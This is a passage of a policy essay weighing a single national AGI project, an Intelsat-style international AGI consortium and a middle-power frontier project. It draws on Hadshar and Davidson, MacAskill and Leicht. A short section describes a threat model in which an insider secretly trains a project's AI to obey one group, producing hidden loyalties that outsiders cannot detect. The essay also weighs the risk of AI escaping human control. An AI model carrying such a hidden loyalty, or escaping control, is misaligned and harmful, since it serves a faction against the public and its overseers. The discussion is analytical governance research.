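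President Trump has considered a much smaller step, government stakes in AI companies. Asked whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he told *TIME* "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The model was the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9% of Intel's shares for $8.9 billion, which did not include a board seat. OpenAI had reportedly discussed offering the government 5%, worth $62.5 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Such a stake would give the government money but little control. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) accordingly discusses these stakes as a question of who shares in the wealth from AI.

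Public ownership would not require a single developer either. The US government owns two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore, and it founded Livermore in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos. A state that nationalised three AI companies could likewise keep them as separate competitors.

### Racing at home and with China

The strategic case for one project is separate from the question of ownership. Hadshar and Davidson examined the strategic case in their Forethought paper, updated in 2025. They use "centralising" to mean merging all Western AGI projects, or closing all but the leading one, and they treat "Western" as mostly American.

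Competing companies have a reason to release models before testing them properly, and a single project would remove that reason. The benefit may be modest, though, because teams inside the project could still race one another, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety. Companies look for faults in rivals' models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

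The effect of a single project on the race with China depends on the size of the American lead, which would be six months if American companies were to reach AGI in 18 months and Chinese ones in 24. A country that is well ahead can stop to test a dangerous system without losing its lead, so speeding up now could let the United States slow down later, when slowing down matters more. But China might react to the American speed-up.

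| | United States reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several American projects | month 18 | month 24 | 6 months |
| One faster American project, no Chinese reaction | month 12 | month 24 | 12 months |
| One faster American project, China centralises too | month 12 | month 18 | 6 months |
| One slower American project, China centralises too | month 20 | month 18 | none (2 months behind) |

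In the third row the lead is the same as at the start, but everyone has six months less to prepare.

A merged project would be faster mainly because it could pool computing power. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the five leading American developers together used 3.6 times as much as OpenAI alone. The computing power used in leading training runs has grown four- or fivefold a year, so a merger would provide a one-time gain equal to roughly ten months of growth. Even that gain assumes the project could use all the chips for the same purpose, although many of them serve customers.

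Several things could cancel the gain. Hadshar and Davidson expect a large public project to be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects would probably produce fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off its chip exports. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, however large its lead.

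Readers replying to the analysis add that teams with identical computing resources can progress at very different speeds, because results depend on thousands of small decisions. One cites nuclear fusion, where research in the 1960s covered many designs but funding later concentrated on the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber, and progress slowed. Another objects that the difficulty of fusion may have caused the concentration, since a very difficult problem needs large machines that only a few projects can afford.

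### Concentration of power

A single project would have more resources than any company has now, and no rival with the expertise to expose its misconduct. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best models cheaply, or at all, so the rest of the world might have much less access to advanced AI. It would probably work more closely with the government, because a president can closely control one project more easily than five.

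Hadshar and Davidson worry that a single project could end in a coup. Someone inside it might secretly train its AI to obey one person or group, and fewer outsiders would be able to detect the hidden loyalty. If that person or group controlled the only advanced AI, they might hold power permanently.

Careful design could reduce the danger. For example, the project could do only the expensive first stage of training and the safety tests, then license the model to many companies to adapt and sell. The law could also forbid the project to lobby, advertise or invest in the media. But a government could later reverse these policies, whereas a company with competitors has to keep serving customers to survive.

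### Security against theft

One project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on each. The government would probably also protect it as it does its own secrets. However, its models would be more valuable, so foreign spies would try harder to steal them and perhaps start earlier. A very large project might be easier to penetrate than several small ones, because it would have more employees and buildings.

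The sharpest replies to the analysis concern this point. A thief needs to steal from only the least secure laboratory, and every additional project adds people who might leak or sell what they know. Suppose that each of five projects has an independent 10% chance a year of losing its model weights. The chance that at least one loses them that year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single project would then be safer unless its greater value to spies raised its risk above 41%.

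Hadshar and Davidson had already argued that the government could provide or require strong security at every company. If all five followed the same strict rules, each one's risk might fall well below 10%. Companies might accept the cost because they could earn so much from AGI. Centralisation would not guarantee secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it.

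Another critic thinks the analysis should compare the security of one project with that of several when their models reach the same level of ability, rather than on the same date, because the danger depends on what the models can do. If a single project reached a dangerous level of ability a year earlier, it would have a year less to prepare its defences.

The same calculation applies to accidents as to theft. If each of five projects had an independent 5% chance of building an AI that caused a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%. But laboratories that use similar methods are likely to make similar mistakes, which reduces the difference in risk between five projects and one. A single large project would also train many models, each of which could cause a catastrophe.

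### A tentative verdict

Hadshar and Davidson's firmest conclusion is that the overall effect of centralisation is very unclear. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They expect China to respond to an American project by speeding up and stealing more, which would remove much of the benefit.

This guess depends on how likely each disaster is. Suppose that a single project would reduce the chance of AI escaping human control by a fifth and raise the chance of permanent dictatorship from 2% to 5%. If the chance of AI escaping control started at 10%, it would fall by two percentage points, less than the three-point rise in the chance of dictatorship. If it started at 40%, it would fall by eight points, and centralisation would look worthwhile to someone who considered the two outcomes equally bad. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misaligned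 AI below 10% and say they have not modelled the comparison.

They also assume that regulation could control the worst of the racing between companies. By late 2026 the United States had only a voluntary accord, which weakens that assumption. But the same government would have to run the single project, and the president would choose its head. Hadshar and Davidson think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects.

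### Is one project inevitable?

Centralisation does not seem inevitable, so it still makes sense to debate whether to have a single project, and not only how to design a good one. Some people think rising training costs will leave only one developer, but a second can enter if revenue is high enough to cover both developers' costs. Hadshar and Davidson add that competition may produce enough innovation to justify the duplication.

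A more serious possibility is that the leader uses AI to improve its own AI and gains a decisive strategic advantage. They suggest three ways to prevent this:

- Outsiders could supervise how the leader trains and uses its models, so that it could not secretly seek influence.
- The government could make it sell cheap access to models close to its best. Customers everywhere would then have nearly the same abilities as the leader.
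- It could have to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with at least ten times less effective compute than its best one.

The weight-sharing rule would limit the leader's advantage in training to a factor of ten. If the leader's effective compute grew 14-fold a year, as in the earlier example of a developer with a growing budget, competitors would be at most about ten months behind. If progress became much faster, the permitted delay might shrink to a few weeks.

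The rule could be hard to enforce, because a developer might hide its best model or charge a price that nobody could pay. A very low price would reduce the developer's incentive to pay for training. The rule also conflicts with security, because thieves could target every competitor that received the weights. Hadshar and Davidson think such measures could make a decisive advantage very unlikely if governments implemented them well, but they don't estimate how likely governments are to do so.

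The remaining argument is that governments will have to take over AI development for national security reasons. Hadshar and Davidson reply that governments can use contracts and rules instead, and the US government's handling of Claude Fable 5 supports their view.

### Intelsat for AGI

An international project could concentrate development without giving one country complete control of it. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes one modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the usual models are less suitable because the Manhattan Project was military and CERN, the European physics laboratory, is scientific, whereas people will probably use AGI mainly for business.

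Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964. Each country's telecommunications body invested in the system and received votes in proportion to its investment. The American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created two years earlier. Comsat held the largest share and managed the system. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965.

| | Intelsat from 1964 | MacAskill's proposal |
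|---|---|---|
| American share | 61% at first | 52% |
| Major decisions | the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points | two-thirds of votes, and two-thirds of founding members |
| Who does the work | Comsat managed, other companies built the satellites | one or more AI companies under contract |
| Permanent agreement | in force from 1973 | within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner |

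The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries that matter to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could invest later. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project without its approval. Half the computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them between the founders, so that no one country could take them for itself.

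The United States could take ordinary decisions alone but would need another 14.7% of the votes for major ones, such as releasing a model or choosing which company builds it. The other founders would together hold 15%. This is close to Intelsat's original rule, under which Comsat needed some foreign support but nobody could overrule it.

Under MacAskill's figures, however, the United States could initially pass the two-thirds threshold alone if unsold shares carried no votes. He reserves 23% of the shares for later investors, so the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. The requirement that two-thirds of the founding members agree would prevent this, but it appears in MacAskill's summary and not in his draft treaty.

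Countries outside the project would share 10% of the equity if they did not attack members or train very large models without permission. Half of that share would be divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, one with a sixth of the world's people would get about 0.9% of the total equity. Countries that broke the rules would lose all trade related to AI.

### Why countries might join or refuse

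In a joint project, the United States would share the cost, recruit foreign researchers who might not help it dominate the world alone, and get priority for scarce chips. Its allies could also put pressure on it. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Without a joint project, the allies might face an American AGI over which they had no influence.

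These reasons are much stronger if governments expect AI progress to accelerate very suddenly, because they might then fear losing all their power to whoever was ahead. MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. The main attraction of a joint project would then be sharing the cost, but the United States can already finance several frontier developers through private markets. Trump's view that "Whoever wins AI wins" also fits badly with a treaty that would let New Zealand's leaders turn off American data centres.

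Rivals may also refuse to join. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. China would have even less reason to accept an American majority in an AGI project, since it already has capable developers. The training limit would not constrain China immediately, because 10²⁷ operations is about 50 times the compute used in the largest known Chinese runs, but China would eventually have to choose between joining the project and developing its own frontier models.

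Intelsat also shows that partners may not accept American control for long. Its permanent agreement limited any member to 40% of the votes. In the early 1970s the United States would launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, only if its owners did not compete with Intelsat by using it commercially. The dispute helped persuade European governments to fund their own rocket, Ariane.

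MacAskill tentatively favours an international project but has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks rapid self-improvement may be less dramatic than he expected, and companies may solve more of the safety problems for ordinary commercial reasons. If so, well-regulated private development would achieve much of what he wants without such an unusual form of government.

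### A frontier project without the United States

The suspension of Fable led Leicht to argue that "middle powers", wealthy and influential countries without a frontier developer, may need a frontier model that Washington cannot withdraw without warning.

*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), an interview with Tom Reed, estimates the project's cost at about $500 billion over four years, rising by $100 billion for every six months of delay. The project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At their rated speeds, these would match nearly 7 million H100s, four times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

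Leicht would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia, and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join when they were ready. He wants the project to work like a private AI company, with well-paid engineers and very little political interference. Each government would appoint one official to deal with the project and commit most of its money in advance so that it could not easily leave.

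At $125 billion a year, the project would cost the EU, Canada and Australia about half a percent of their combined annual output. Leicht compares it to buying a warplane, which a country buys without expecting a financial return. It can also be compared to insurance. If losing American AI for a year cost these countries 5% of their output, the project would be worth its price when the chance of that loss was above 10% a year. If they could fall back on open-weight models and lost only 1%, the chance would have to exceed 50%. The 5% and 1% losses are invented, but they show why the case for the project depends so much on how far open models lag behind.

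The United States could try to stop the project by imposing tariffs, sharing less intelligence, or refusing to let Nvidia export the chips. It could also cut off access to the American AI agents that programmers now depend on to build new models. In return, coalition members could threaten to withhold ASML's machines or South Korean memory chips. Washington's easiest response might be to offer one member, such as Britain, new data centres and guaranteed access if it left the coalition.

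Leicht himself thinks the project probably won't happen, because no finance ministry would now borrow so much for something with no clear customers. He would prefer middle powers to build data centres quickly and offer them to American AI companies, on condition that people in those countries get the same models as Americans. Companies with expensive equipment abroad would then have a reason to lobby Washington against another suspension. This would spread hardware across more countries but leave development with the current leaders.

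The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests that the same countries first try a cheaper step, combining their bargaining power to demand access to American models. They would save $500 billion if the alliance held, and could use it to build a model if the demand failed. Such threats have a poor record. ASML's monopoly has brought the company more American pressure and the Netherlands little influence, because the United States can retaliate over defence and finance. A group of countries could make stronger threats, but guywj admits that Washington could split it just as it could split Leicht's coalition.

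Airbus is a more encouraging precedent. European governments supported it against American aircraft makers, and it eventually overtook Boeing. But that took about three decades, and an airliner can sell for that long, whereas buyers may abandon an AI model within months. A slow European project could spend its whole budget without ever offering a product better than the free ones.

### What Europe has planned

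European plans are much smaller than this. Paris Peace Forum's *A blueprint for multinational advanced AI development* puts the EU's AI factories and planned "gigafactories" at more than €20 billion. The factories are public computing centres for companies and researchers. The gigafactories are much larger data centres, and five of them should have over 100,000 AI chips each. Jupiter, a German supercomputer already running, has 24,000.

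Five gigafactories of that size would have 500,000 chips, about a sixth of the number in Leicht's plan, for about a twentieth of the money. At his ratio of spending to chips, €20 billion would pay for only roughly 140,000. His budget includes four years of staff and running costs, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gigafactories will probably need a lot of additional private money. They would also provide only hardware, and Europe would still lack a frontier developer to use it. If many smaller companies shared the chips, they would make development more distributed rather than create a single European project.

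The blueprint proposes to combine such resources with those of other "bridge powers" while they can still afford frontier training. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who have moved to American companies, so it better indicates whom Europe might attract than whom it already has. The blueprint also cites DeepSeek's low costs as encouraging, but DeepSeek's success shows only that a developer can cheaply follow the leaders, not overtake them.

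The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* calls for a "CERN for AI", an institution that several countries would jointly govern and equip to train frontier models. CERN costs its members less than $2 billion a year, whereas Leicht's project would cost more than 60 times as much. CERN also publishes its results, so its members have less to disagree about than the joint owners of a frontier model would.

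Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* casts doubt on whether any coalition can match American spending. Five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, over five times the yearly cost of Leicht's plan, and much of that will go to AI. Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on important regulated uses, where security and legal control matter more than price. The operators of a hospital system or power grid may not need the world's best model, but they need to know that no foreign government can turn off the one they use.

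Italy's Five Star Movement has called for state-run AI so that public institutions do not depend on large technology companies. Il Foglio objects that private Italian or European companies could also keep data under national control. The Canadian developer Cohere agreed in April 2026 to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha. Such a merger pools money and staff across borders without a treaty, but the combined company would still be far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

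Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a one-year delay would cost an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Chips and other computing equipment make up most of the cost of a data centre and are priced about the same everywhere, so only very large subsidies make a difference. European governments might therefore gain more by approving sites and power connections quickly than by spending the same money on grants.

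Existing cooperation is modest but practical. Swiss public institutions built Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, using about a third as much computing as the largest Chinese training runs. Taipei Times (2025) reports that computing centres in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia have pooled capacity to run it for the public. Apertus is well below the frontier, so it has not replaced American AI, but each partner can keep running it if another withdraws.
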